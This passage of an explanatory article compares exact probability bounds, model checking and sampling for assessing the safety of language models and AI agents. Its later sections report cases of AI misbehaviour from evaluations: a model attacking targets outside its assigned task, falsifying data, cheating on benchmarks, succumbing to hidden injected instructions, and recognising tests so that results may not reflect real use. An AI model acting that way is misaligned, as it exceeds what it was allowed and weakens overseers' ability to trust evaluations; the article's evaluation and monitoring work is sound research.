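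The probability of a good draft is exactly 0.9. The model writes a first word with probability 0.9, and then switches before it stops with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 1/9, so a draft is bad with probability 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. The bounds approach 0.9 but never meet, because a draft can repeat a word any number of times.

The bounds are true at every row, so one can stop after any of them. If the agent's designers require at least 0.95, two forward passes are enough to show that the model fails, since the upper bound is then 0.94. If they require 0.85, four passes show that it succeeds, but no number of passes would decide a requirement of exactly 0.9.

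These bounds can also be used to bound how often the whole agent sends a bad message. After five passes, the rate of bad drafts lies between 0.099 and 0.108. Substituting these two rates for 0.1 in the agent's equation gives a probability of sending a bad message between 0.00109 and 0.00121. This assumes that the agent starts every new draft from the same prompt. If it showed the model the rejected draft, the new prompt would need its own bounds.

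In the example, "yes no" counts as bad before the draft is finished because no later token can undo the contradiction. For other properties, BEAVER can check only the complete response. In a small example by Wadhwa and colleagues, early checks save three of eight forward passes and lower the upper bound from 0.91 to 0.83.

BEAVER stops when no unfinished prefix has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it has used its budget of forward passes. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would stop after the fourth row of the table. A longer prefix is never more probable than its beginning, so by taking the most probable prefix first, BEAVER expands only prefixes above the tolerance. Any other method that expands one prefix per pass must expand those prefixes too, so none can reach the tolerance in fewer passes.

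The gap between the bounds can still be much larger than the tolerance, because thousands of prefixes that each have a probability below 0.001 can together account for a third of the total probability. To save memory, BEAVER also discards very unlikely tokens and counts their probability as unsettled, which keeps the bounds valid.

### Tests on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five models with downloadable weights and between 4 and 70 billion parameters. There were three tasks with 300 prompts each:

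- **Privacy.** The model sees a name and should supply the e-mail address. A response is a violation if it contains one of 3,294 real addresses from the Enron e-mail archive.
- **Secure code.** The model continues a C or C++ program that breaks off just before an insecure line. A set of pattern-matching rules decides whether the continuation is insecure too.
- **Toxicity.** The model finishes a sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify scores the result.

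Every prompt also contained instructions that pressed the model to comply. Responses had at most 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below 0.9, and as safe otherwise. If the lower bound on that probability is below 0.9 and the upper bound is above it, the prompt remains unclassified.

| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Open with the baseline | Secure code: risky / safe / open | Open with the baseline |
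|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 158 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 183 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 248 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 268 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 207 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 232 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 266 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 149 |

Across all five models, BEAVER certified toxicity prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as the baseline did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On secure code, it certified prompts as risky 1.2 times as often. On privacy, the two methods agreed on almost every prompt, but the baseline needed 13 times as many forward passes. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the toxicity and secure-code tasks.

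The baseline draws complete responses at random, checks each one, and adds its known probability to the total for good responses or the total for bad ones. A repeated response adds nothing, so in the three-token example only the first draw of "yes" adds its 0.48. The baseline's bounds are as certain as BEAVER's, unlike a statistical interval, because chance decides only which responses it checks.

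This method is weak because a single long response usually has a tiny probability. On the toxicity prompts for Qwen2.5-14B, the baseline averaged 2,286 passes per prompt, and its bounds still averaged 0.002 and 0.977.

### What ordinary sampling could have decided

A statistician would count the violations in the same responses instead of adding up probabilities. The limit was 2,500 forward passes per prompt, enough for about 78 responses of 32 tokens. A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 78 responses is at most about 0.23 wide, while the baseline left a gap of 0.975 on those toxicity prompts. So a bound with no sampling error can be much wider than a sampled one. Unlike the baseline, a statistical interval uses the drawn responses to estimate what the undrawn ones are like.

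With 78 responses, the interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold in these cases:

- With at most 2 violations, the prompt is safe.
- With 14 or more violations, the prompt is risky.
- With 3 to 13 violations, the prompt stays open.

A prompt with a 30% chance of a violation would get the verdict "risky" more than 99% of the time. One with a 1% chance would get the verdict "safe" about 96% of the time, but one with a 5% chance would get it only about 25% of the time. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER's upper bounds imply that on average at least 68% of the probability goes to toxic responses. Counting violations in sampled responses would have easily exposed most such prompts, although the baseline certified only 52 of the 300. The factor of 7.6 therefore measures BEAVER's advantage over another method that gives certain bounds, and we can infer little from it about sampling in general.

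The comparison between BEAVER itself and ordinary sampling is less one-sided, because BEAVER often stopped long before its budget ran out. Wadhwa and colleagues also ran Qwen3-4B with a smaller tolerance and a larger budget, which allows a comparison at equal compute.

| Task | Forward passes per prompt | BEAVER's average gap | Responses for the same cost | Widest possible 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
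| Toxicity | 561 | 0.224 | 17 | 0.49 |
| Toxicity | 4,068 | 0.178 | 127 | 0.18 |
| Secure code | 1,161 | 0.247 | 36 | 0.34 |
| Secure code | 6,126 | 0.153 | 191 | 0.15 |

BEAVER does better when few passes are available. With several thousand passes, sampling does at least as well and probably better, since its intervals are narrower than the table's worst case when violations are rare or very common. Sampling also improves more as passes are added. Seven times as many passes narrowed BEAVER's gap on toxicity by only a fifth, while seven times as many responses narrow a sampled interval by more than half.

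BEAVER's verdicts have no sampling error, whereas up to 15 of 300 separate 95% confidence intervals from sampling may be expected to miss the true value.

### When a few responses hold most of the probability

Exact bounds work best when the model concentrates its probability on a few responses. In the privacy task, BEAVER needed an average of only 19 forward passes per prompt, and the average gap between its upper and lower bounds was at most 0.043 for every model. Sampling a single 16-token response takes almost as many passes, and one response provides little information for any statistical method.

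The probability of reproducing memorised text is also concentrated in a few sequences. Cooper and colleagues wanted to know how likely a model is to reproduce a training passage with at most a few tokens changed. Trillions of slightly altered versions count as a match, but nearly all of them have negligible probability. Their method follows the 20 most probable prefixes at each length and adds up the probabilities of the matching texts it finds. This gives a guaranteed lower bound with about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 7B, the bound was about 0.01, or 89% of an estimate from 10,000 samples, while 20 ordinary samples contained no match.

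A search can also find bad responses that are far too rare for sampling. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activity to guide the search towards prefixes that resemble the beginnings of harmful answers. If the guidance is poor, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer is weak but still true. They tested four harmful requests with a budget of 1,000 tokens each. At temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, sampling produced no harmful answer, so its intervals started at 0 and had upper limits between 0.05 and 0.28. The search proved lower bounds between about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 4 × 10⁻⁷.

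Such a bound refutes the claim that a model never gives a harmful answer, but a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁴ gives little reason to worry. The bound also does not limit how high the probability might be. When Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented this method and gave it the same budget as BEAVER, it certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did in every comparison. It also cannot certify any prompt as safe.

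### Checking extracted chains in PRISM

One can save part of the tree as a Markov chain and check it with an existing model checker instead of writing a special program. Spieker and colleagues did this with a GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part. The model takes six features of the part, such as its geometry and tolerance, and outputs a sequence of operations such as milling or grinding. It is tiny by current standards, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens.

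Their program gives a token its own branch if its probability is at least 0.5%. It sends all other tokens, and any path whose total probability falls below 0.0001, to a single final state labelled "low probability". PRISM then calculates how likely the model is to reach each kind of final state. As with BEAVER, the true probability of a good outcome lies between the calculated figure and that figure plus the discarded probability.

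They checked eight versions of the model, trained on between 1% and 70% of the data. The version trained on 15% got every test part right. Such accuracy tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. In the extracted chains for this version, an average of only 0.907 of the probability went to valid completions that the program had retained, and the other 0.093 went to the "low probability" state.

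The true probability of a valid plan is between 0.907 and 1, because the discarded paths may also be valid. A model that samples its tokens will leave the well-tested path about one time in eleven and follow one that nobody has checked, a risk the test score does not reflect. For the version trained on 70% of the data, the retained share was 0.974.

The discarded paths matter even more when checking for plans that violate the required order. A plan must begin with an operation that gives the part its basic shape, and finishing operations must come last. For every version trained on at least 10% of the data, PRISM returned a probability of exactly 0 for a plan in the wrong order. That answer is correct for the extracted chain, but the chain omits the discarded paths, any of which could be in the wrong order. For the version trained on 15%, the calculation shows only that the average probability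 of a wrongly ordered plan is between 0 and 0.093. A nonzero result would have proved that the model can produce a wrongly ordered plan, since the model can produce every retained path. For example, the version trained on 1% of the data produces a wrongly ordered plan that starts with grinding with probability 0.0035.

To prove an upper bound on the probability of a violation, one has to prove a lower bound on the probability of its opposite. If a correctly ordered plan has probability at least 0.9, a wrongly ordered one has probability at most 0.1. Spieker and colleagues could prove the 0.9 bound for 25% of the test parts when the model was trained on 10% of the data, for 97% when it was trained on 30%, and for all of them when it was trained on 50% or more.

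They then applied the same program to a model with 87 million parameters that writes chemical formulas. Its chains had about 13,000 states on average, and extracting one took eight minutes. Among the 90 prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, about two thirds of the probability on complete formulas belonged to chemically impossible molecules. But complete formulas made up only a quarter of the total probability, so the bounds are loose.

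*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents an earlier tool that extracts chains from larger models, such as Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and checks them in Storm. The chains cover only 2 to 10 tokens, and one for five tokens of Mistral 7B had about 260,000 states. In that experiment, the tool kept the most likely tokens at each step until they held 80% of the probability, with a limit of 15 tokens. If each step keeps just 80%, five steps keep only 33%. The reported probability that the text would lean towards male terms, 0.0365, is therefore a lower bound, and the chain it comes from may leave out two thirds of the total probability.

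Language models can also make the open choices in a Markov decision process. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), small models choose each move in simple games and trading tasks, and Storm analyses the resulting Markov chain. A fixed random seed makes each model give the same answer in the same situation, so the method needs no token probabilities. On a slippery frozen lake, four of the five models fell into the water with probability 0.96 or higher, compared with 0.18 for a conventionally trained program. Mistral 7B never fell in, but it could reach only four squares and never the goal.

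### From one prompt to many

Each of these bounds holds for a single prompt, but users send many. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore combine the bounds with sampling. They define a large collection of prompts, draw 300 at random, and run BEAVER on each. They count how many prompts BEAVER certified as risky and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of such prompts in the whole collection.

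For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 281 of the 300 toxicity prompts as risky. At 95% confidence, it would certify between 90% and 96% of the full collection of 5,000 prompts. Each verdict is certain, so the 5% chance of error comes only from the choice of prompts. If the verdicts also came from samples, the calculation would have to allow for mistakes in them.

The result also gives some information about how failures are spread across prompts, which a simple failure rate does not. Suppose a tester draws one response to each of many prompts and finds that 5% are bad. Every prompt might have a 5% chance of a bad response, or one prompt in twenty might always get one. By the 0.9 threshold, no prompt is risky in the first case and 5% of prompts are in the second.

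BEAVER leaves some prompts undecided, so only the lower end of the interval bounds the true share of risky prompts. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, it certified 54 prompts as risky, which gives an interval from 14% to 23%. Another 104 prompts stayed undecided, and if all of those were risky, the share in the sample would be over half. A safety claim requires counting the prompts that BEAVER certified as safe. There were 142 of those, so at 95% confidence at least about 42% of the collection is safe.

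The same combination works for models that reason before they answer. The reasoning is too long to enumerate, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled it and used BEAVER to bound the short answer that follows. When the model had drafted code in its reasoning and that code passed the security rules, BEAVER still certified the answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. In the cases they inspected, the drafted code stopped before the insecure line, but the answer contained it.

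### Limits of the bounds

Length is the most serious obstacle. If a model writes each token with probability 0.8, a particular response of 32 tokens has a probability of about 0.0008, which is below the tolerance of 0.001 that BEAVER used. Even at 0.98 per token, a response of 500 tokens has a probability of only about 0.00004. When answers are long, almost all of the probability is spread over responses like these, so the bounds stay close to 0 and 1. A sampled interval doesn't have this problem, because 78 long responses are as informative as 78 short ones, although they take more compute to generate.

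The bounds also depend on how the model chooses its tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues used temperature 1, while many products use a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. When they repeated the secure-code test on Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7 and without the least likely tokens, 142 of the 300 verdicts changed. Only 9 prompts stayed open, down from 144, and the test took about a quarter of the forward passes. A developer who knows a product's final settings can get better bounds for less work by using them in the test. Bounds computed at temperature 1 don't apply to a product that uses different settings.

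A bound is also only as meaningful as its oracle. BEAVER can prove that a response will get a Detoxify score of at least 0.5 with a certain probability, but the classifier's scores may not match what people find toxic. The choice of cutoff also affects the result. In earlier tests on Llama-3.1-8B, raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts from 243 to 201 out of 318. Repeating the same analysis changed between 3 and 6 of 300 verdicts, because the model's probabilities varied slightly from run to run.

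Finally, BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities. Developers can read them for their own models, and so can anyone who has downloaded a model's weights. Outsiders who can only send prompts to a company's server usually have to rely on sampling.

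## When the model or the test runs differ from the real system

The figure of 1/901 is exact only because the agent's table gives exact probabilities. In practice, those probabilities are estimates. Suppose the checker's 1% miss rate comes from a trial in which it passed 2 of 200 bad drafts. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the miss rate then runs from about 0.12% to 3.6%.

With a miss rate of *a*, the agent's equation becomes h = 0.1 × (a + (1 − a)h), which gives

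h = a/(9 + a).

This grows with *a*, so the ends of the interval for *a* give the range for *h*, from about 0.00013 to 0.0040. The arithmetic behind 1/901 was correct, but on this evidence the agent might fail an eighth as often as that, or three and a half times as often. The table implies that the agent fails with probability at most 0.002, but the trial does not establish this.

### Carrying the uncertainty through the calculation

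An interval Markov chain gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) lets an adversary choose each probability within its range, just as the earlier calculation let an adversary choose between two checkers. The paper mentions models learned from limited data as a natural source of such ranges.

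The rate of bad drafts is usually an estimate too. Suppose the 200 bad drafts come from a log of 2,000 drafts. To be 95% confident that the ranges for the rate of bad drafts and the miss rate are both right, we can allow each a 2.5% chance of error. The rate of bad drafts is then between 0.085 and 0.116, and the miss rate between 0.0008 and 0.040. A program finds the worst case by giving the next states with the highest chance of failure as much probability as the ranges allow. Here, 11.6% bad drafts and 4% misses give a failure probability of 0.0052. In the best case, the failure probability is 0.00008.

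The final range has the same 95% confidence, because the calculation involves no chance and its result can be wrong only if at least one of the input ranges is wrong. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses this argument for whole models, dividing the permitted error probability among all the transitions. With 1,000 transitions, each may have an error probability of just 0.00005, but for a range of the same width, Hoeffding's inequality then requires only 2.9 times as many observations per transition as it would for a single transition at 5%.

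But the model doesn't add any information to the log. The same 2,000 drafts make up 1,802 finished runs, 2 of which ended in a bad message. Estimating the probability of a bad message directly from those runs gives an interval from 0.00013 to 0.0040, which is narrower than the range from the interval chain and assumes only that the runs are independent.

A model helps when its parts can be tested separately. If a tester gives the checker 2,000 deliberately bad drafts and the checker misses 20, the range for *h* narrows to 0.0007–0.0017, assuming the 10% rate of bad drafts is right. A tester would need about 18,000 complete runs to see 20 failures. Testing the checker separately can replace those runs only if the planted drafts are as hard to catch as the agent's own.

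Interval chains cannot express a dependency between two transitions, as *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) points out. Suppose a program sends each draft to server A with an unknown probability *p* between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise to server B. A fault occurs only if the first draft goes to A and the second to B. Its probability is p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25. An interval chain lets *p* be 0.6 for the first draft and 0.4 for the second, so it gives a valid but loose upper bound of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. One way to avoid this is to derive a formula in the unknown quantities, like a/(9 + a), and then put the intervals into it. The technique in *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) works this way.

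Ranges that include zero cause a different problem. If the checker had missed none of the 200 bad drafts, its miss rate would be between 0 and 0.018. The agent never sends a bad message if the rate is exactly 0, but sometimes does if it is any higher, so the trial cannot settle whether every run is free of bad messages. Bahmani and colleagues show that verification becomes harder in general when ranges include zero, because it turns into a kind of game. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* keeps the lower end of every range slightly above zero, which amounts to assuming that we already know which transitions are possible.

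### Chains learned from agents' logs

Nobody can write down a table for an agent that runs a household or repairs software, but one can try to learn a chain from its logs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this to stop an agent before it does something unsafe. An expert chooses some true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for ten minutes". A state records which of these are true. The program counts how often each transition between states occurs in the logs, then adds one to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, so that none of these gets probability zero just because it is missing from the logs.

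While the agent works, the program looks up the agent's current state and uses PRISM to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe. If the probability falls below a threshold, the program either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and learned each chain from 30 runs.

| Response to a predicted violation | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
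|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |

The warnings clearly helped, but the predicted probabilities have no useful guarantee. The paper's theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the learned probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one, but it requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household chains. A weaker version, which the researchers used for a driving simulator, requires between 185 and 1,016. Okamoto's bound also requires 185 runs to estimate a single probability directly to within 0.1. The researchers acknowledge that 30 runs are too few to certify the model, and say they wanted to find out whether the monitor was useful anyway.

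Estimating probabilities from a small number of test runs is less of a problem for common failures than for rare ones. Thirty runs of the message-sending agent would typically contain 33 drafts, 3 of them bad and all 3 rejected. The plain frequencies then give a failure probability of 0. Adding one to each count gives a miss rate of 1/5 and a bad-draft rate of 4/35, so the estimated failure probability is 0.025, about 23 times the true value.

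In the driving tests, the monitor's performance depended heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its average warning time in the seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. With a threshold of 0.7, it gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate on safe runs was 100%. Dantas and colleagues, who cite the household result in their survey, give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade for certainty because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

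*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a similar program, TraceToChain, for estimating how reliably an agent completes its tasks. The program represents each logged step by features such as the tool used, an error code or whether the step is a retry. It then groups similar steps into states automatically, so no expert has to define them. Typical states are "plan", "tool call" and "retry", and every run ends in success or failure. The program gives 95% intervals for the transition probabilities. In the paper's examples, these intervals are typically about 0.1 wide and sometimes more than 0.3.

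In the main test, the program learned a chain from 200 runs and predicted what share of another 200 would have succeeded after any given number of steps. Across seven simulated agents, the largest error was 0.053. That may be accurate enough for a success rate, but it is nearly 50 times the message-sending agent's failure probability. The runs also came from artificial Markov chains with added noise, so the test shows that the program can recover a chain when there is one, but does not show whether real agents behave like chains.

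### One state standing for two

Suppose the message-sending agent first opens a file, which is public half the time and confidential half the time, and then drafts and sends a message. It always writes to an outsider after a public file and to a colleague after a confidential one, so it never leaks anything.

Suppose a learned chain has a single state called *drafting*. In the logs, half of all drafts go to outsiders and half contain the confidential file. The chain gives each a probability of 0.5 and multiplies them, so the probability of a leak comes out at 0.25. With these frequencies, an agent that never sends the file to outsiders and one that always does would produce the same chain, although their true leak probabilities are 0 and 0.5. Every frequency in the chain is correct. The error comes from merging drafts with and without the file into one state when the agent sends them to different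 recipients, and more data would not reduce it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their theorem bounds the error from having too few runs, but not the error from a poor choice of states. A chain read directly from a language model's token probabilities avoids the problem because each state contains the whole text so far.

TraceToChain tests whether a run's next state depends on earlier states as well as the current one. One check compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the chain's prediction. The other tests whether taking the previous state into account improves the predictions enough to justify the added complexity. The researchers tried both on 15 sets of runs from a process that did depend on the previous state. The first check accepted the chain for all 15 sets, and the second rejected it for all 15. A chain can therefore predict the length of successful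 runs correctly and still be wrong about the sequence of states within them.

The second check looks back only one extra step. It would catch the leak example, because the file comes immediately before the draft. But if the agent formatted every draft before sending it, the state before *formatting* would always be *drafting*, and the check would find nothing.

Merging harms a proof much less. If the merged model keeps every step that any of the original states could take, merging only adds runs, as in the earlier proof that ignored whether a draft was good or bad. In the leak example, a proof attempt would fail because the merged model contains a path from the confidential file to an outsider. That is a false alarm, whereas 0.25 is too low for the agent that leaks half the time. A model built from logs loses this protection if it omits steps the system could take but the logs don't show.

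The same caution can work for probabilities. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022), which concerns the control of physical systems, divides a continuous space into regions. Each sampled next position is then a small area that may straddle a boundary. The lower bound on a transition's probability counts only the samples entirely inside the target region, and the upper bound also counts those partly inside. Merging positions into regions therefore widens the range between the bounds instead of distorting the answer.

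### Inputs that differ from the test

A failure rate is an average over inputs, so it can hide large differences between them. Suppose one request in nine is hard, and each of the message-sending agent's drafts is bad with probability 0.5 on hard requests and always good on the rest. About one draft in ten is still bad overall, and the agent still fails on about 0.0011 of requests. But all of those failures are on hard requests, where the agent fails 1 time in 101.

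If half of all requests turn out to be hard after release, the failure rate rises to 0.005. The test's interval was correct for the mixture of requests in the test. We can extend it to other mixtures if we know how much the mixture might change. If no kind of request becomes more than *k* times as common, the failure rate is at most *k* times as high. In this example, *k* is 4.5. No such *k* exists for a kind of request that never appeared in the test.

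Agents can also cause such changes themselves. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that trained mainly in one corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain none of the forklifts that drive there. Monitoring can have a similar effect, because an agent that receives warnings behaves differently from the one in the logs. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

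A small change in the wording of a test's instructions can change the estimate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model faced a difficult cybersecurity task in a simulated environment. The model attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 95% intervals, roughly 9% to 15% and 0.05% to 1.4%, don't overlap, so each estimate is sound only for the version of the instructions tested.

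People looking for failures choose hard requests rather than drawing them at random. Sending the message-sending agent 500 hard requests gives a better than 99% chance of getting at least one bad message, so evaluators often report success over several attempts. The security company Gray Swan estimated that attackers who hide instructions in the material GPT-6 Astra reads would succeed at least once in 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If all the scenarios were equally difficult and the attempts independent, 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. It could also mean that the attack nearly always works in a few scenarios and never in the rest.

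A bound on the average gives almost no information about the worst input. If one request in a million always produced a bad message, 1,497 random test requests would have only a 0.15% chance of including it. A proof for all inputs would cover that request. For example, the proof that the agent sends nothing unchecked holds for hard requests and requests from attackers, because it doesn't depend on what the drafts contain. A proof for a limited region of inputs guarantees nothing outside that region.

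### Models that recognise tests

Even realistic test inputs can give misleading results if a model detects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures this ability, known as evaluation awareness, and how easily models can identify a particular test.

OpenAI measured evaluation awareness in a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. For each task, GPT-6 Astra continued a real conversation from its last turn, while another language model imitated the tools. Its written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original conversations, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

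The monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 73 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra, a reduction of 53%. The reduction was about 57% without the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain the improvement. But models sometimes recognise a test without saying so, as Anthropic reported of its own Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Awareness of being tested was much more common in tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. In one of Apollo's scenarios, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, with a narrow 95% interval of 0.10% to 0.27%. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour here were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given the level of awareness and the short time available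 for testing.

If a model recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those, the measured rate of misbehaviour is half the rate in the tests it doesn't recognise. Doubling the measured rate would correct for this only if the unrecognised tests resemble real use. If the model recognises every test, the results contain no information about its behaviour in real use, however many runs there are.

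The evidence on whether models act on this awareness is mixed. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of that model's internal representations of fake or suspicious situations. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), however, cites one study in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and another in which models' stated awareness had little effect on their behaviour. These results don't settle the question for newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

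### Which evidence each gap affects

| Gap | Proof about every run | Probability computed from a model | Interval from runs of the real agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property leaves out something important | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| The model leaves out a step the agent can take | Affected | Affected | Affected only if the tests never trigger that step |
| The model's probabilities are wrong | Unaffected | Affected | Unaffected |
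| The model merges unlike states | Still valid if the model keeps every possible step | Affected | Unaffected |
| Real inputs differ from test inputs | Unaffected if the proof covers all inputs | Affected if the probabilities come from tests | Affected |
| The agent behaves differently in tests | Unaffected if the model includes both behaviours | Affected if the probabilities come from tests | Affected |

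An error in the property being checked is the only fault that always affects proofs, probabilistic model checking and sampled estimates alike. A proof depends on the fewest things, but nothing in it guards against a step missing from the model, and collecting more data about the steps already there doesn't fix the omission.

One can make a rough allowance for such errors. Suppose that at each step, given that the model has been right so far, it is wrong with probability at most ε. It is then right for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. A property proved in the model holds in reality as long as the model is right, so it holds for *n* steps with at least that probability. For ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this bound is only about 0.37. To get 0.99 over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 0.00001. Showing that by sampling, at 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 steps without a discrepancy.

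The allowance is pessimistic because it treats every error in the model as a failure, but it can matter even for short runs. The message-sending agent takes 2.2 steps per run on average, so with ε = 0.001 the allowance adds about 0.0022 to its failure probability, twice the calculated value of 1/901.

The probability of some modelling errors doesn't grow with the number of steps the agent takes. For example, the agent's program may contain a recovery routine, missing from the model, that sends unchecked drafts after a crash. If there is a 5% chance that it does, and the model is otherwise correct, the proof that nothing goes out unchecked has a 95% chance of applying to the real agent, whether the agent takes ten steps or a million.

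## Why the three are mistaken for one another

If someone reports that the message-sending agent fails with probability 0.0011, the reader can't tell from the number whether it came from solving the agent's equation or from counting 11 bad messages in 10,000 runs.

### One tool, two methods

PRISM can answer the same query about the same model by probabilistic model checking or by sampling. A user right-clicks a property such as P=? [ F "bad" ] and chooses either "Verify" or "Simulate". On the command line, adding -sim switches from calculation to sampling.

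For threshold questions, both commands can return just "true" or "false". With -sim, PRISM uses Wald's sequential test by default, so copying only "true" into a safety document leaves out the test's error limits.

If the model contains open choices, the two commands also compute different quantities, because a calculation can find the worst case while the simulator makes those choices at random. According to PRISM's manual, the simulator displays a warning when it does this, but only the person who ran the simulation sees it.

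Knowing that a result came from Storm doesn't help much in identifying its grade of evidence. The QComp 2020 competition sorted results into tracks called "correct", "floating-point correct", "ε-correct", "probably ε-correct" and "often ε-correct", and Budde and colleagues report that Storm entered all of them. "We checked it with Storm" could therefore refer to an exact fraction or to a number that is usually accurate to within 0.1%.

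### The same words for different things

"Exact" has at least three meanings. In Storm's exact mode, the program calculates with fractions and doesn't round. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls a neural network verifier exact if it always determines whether a counterexample exists, while a conservative one may decline to answer. Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval exact because it uses the true distribution of the number of failures instead of approximating it with a bell curve.

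That last kind of exactness is easy to misunderstand, because the interval still comes from random runs and may miss the true value. Its coverage isn't exactly 95% either. For 10,000 runs of the message-sending agent, the interval contains the true value, 1/901, about 97% of the time.

"Sound" also has more than one meaning. A sound neural network verifier never certifies a false claim, whereas a sound statistical method may produce a false interval up to 5% of the time. PRISM's manual uses "probabilistic guarantee" for one of its sampling methods, and a careless summary can shorten that to "guarantee".

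"Lower bound" is sometimes used even more loosely. When BEAVER gives a lower bound on a probability, the true value cannot be below it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls its measured cheating rates "lower-bound estimates" because the automated monitor that read the runs may have missed some cheating. This caution is sensible, but the true rate could still be lower than the estimate if the sample contained unusually many cheating runs or the monitor flagged runs with no cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, is more careful and describes similar figures as what its current tool detected, not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

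### Two probabilities in one percentage

"The agent is 99% safe" might mean that it fails in 1% of runs. It might also mean that a tester is 99% confident that the failure rate is below some bound that the sentence doesn't give. A tester who sees 299 runs without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1%. After 2,301 runs without a failure, the tester can be 99% confident that it is at most 0.2%. Either result could be reported as "99% safe", although the first allows a failure rate five times as high.

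The "Confidence" setting in PRISM's simulator makes this mistake easy. Its value is the permitted chance of error, so a user who wants 95% confidence has to enter 0.05. Suppose someone enters 0.95 instead, with a margin of 0.01, and selects Hérault and colleagues' method. The program then does only 3,723 runs instead of 18,445, and it guarantees only that the error will exceed the margin at most 95% of the time.

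News reports add to the confusion. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives Grok a "cheat probability" of 78% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The benchmark measures how often a model takes shortcuts in a particular set of tasks, but a reader could take the figure to mean that the testers are 78% sure Grok is a cheat.

### A certificate with sampled inputs

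A result can also come from several steps, and people tend to classify it by the last one. For example, ProbGuard uses the probabilistic model checker PRISM to calculate its predictions for household agents, but these are still estimates because the Markov chain that PRISM checks comes from logged runs.

Randomised smoothing is the standard example of such a mixture. It protects an image classifier against small malicious changes to a picture by building a new, "smoothed" classifier from an existing neural network. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the network is most likely to give a noisy copy of the image, in which every pixel value has been changed by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

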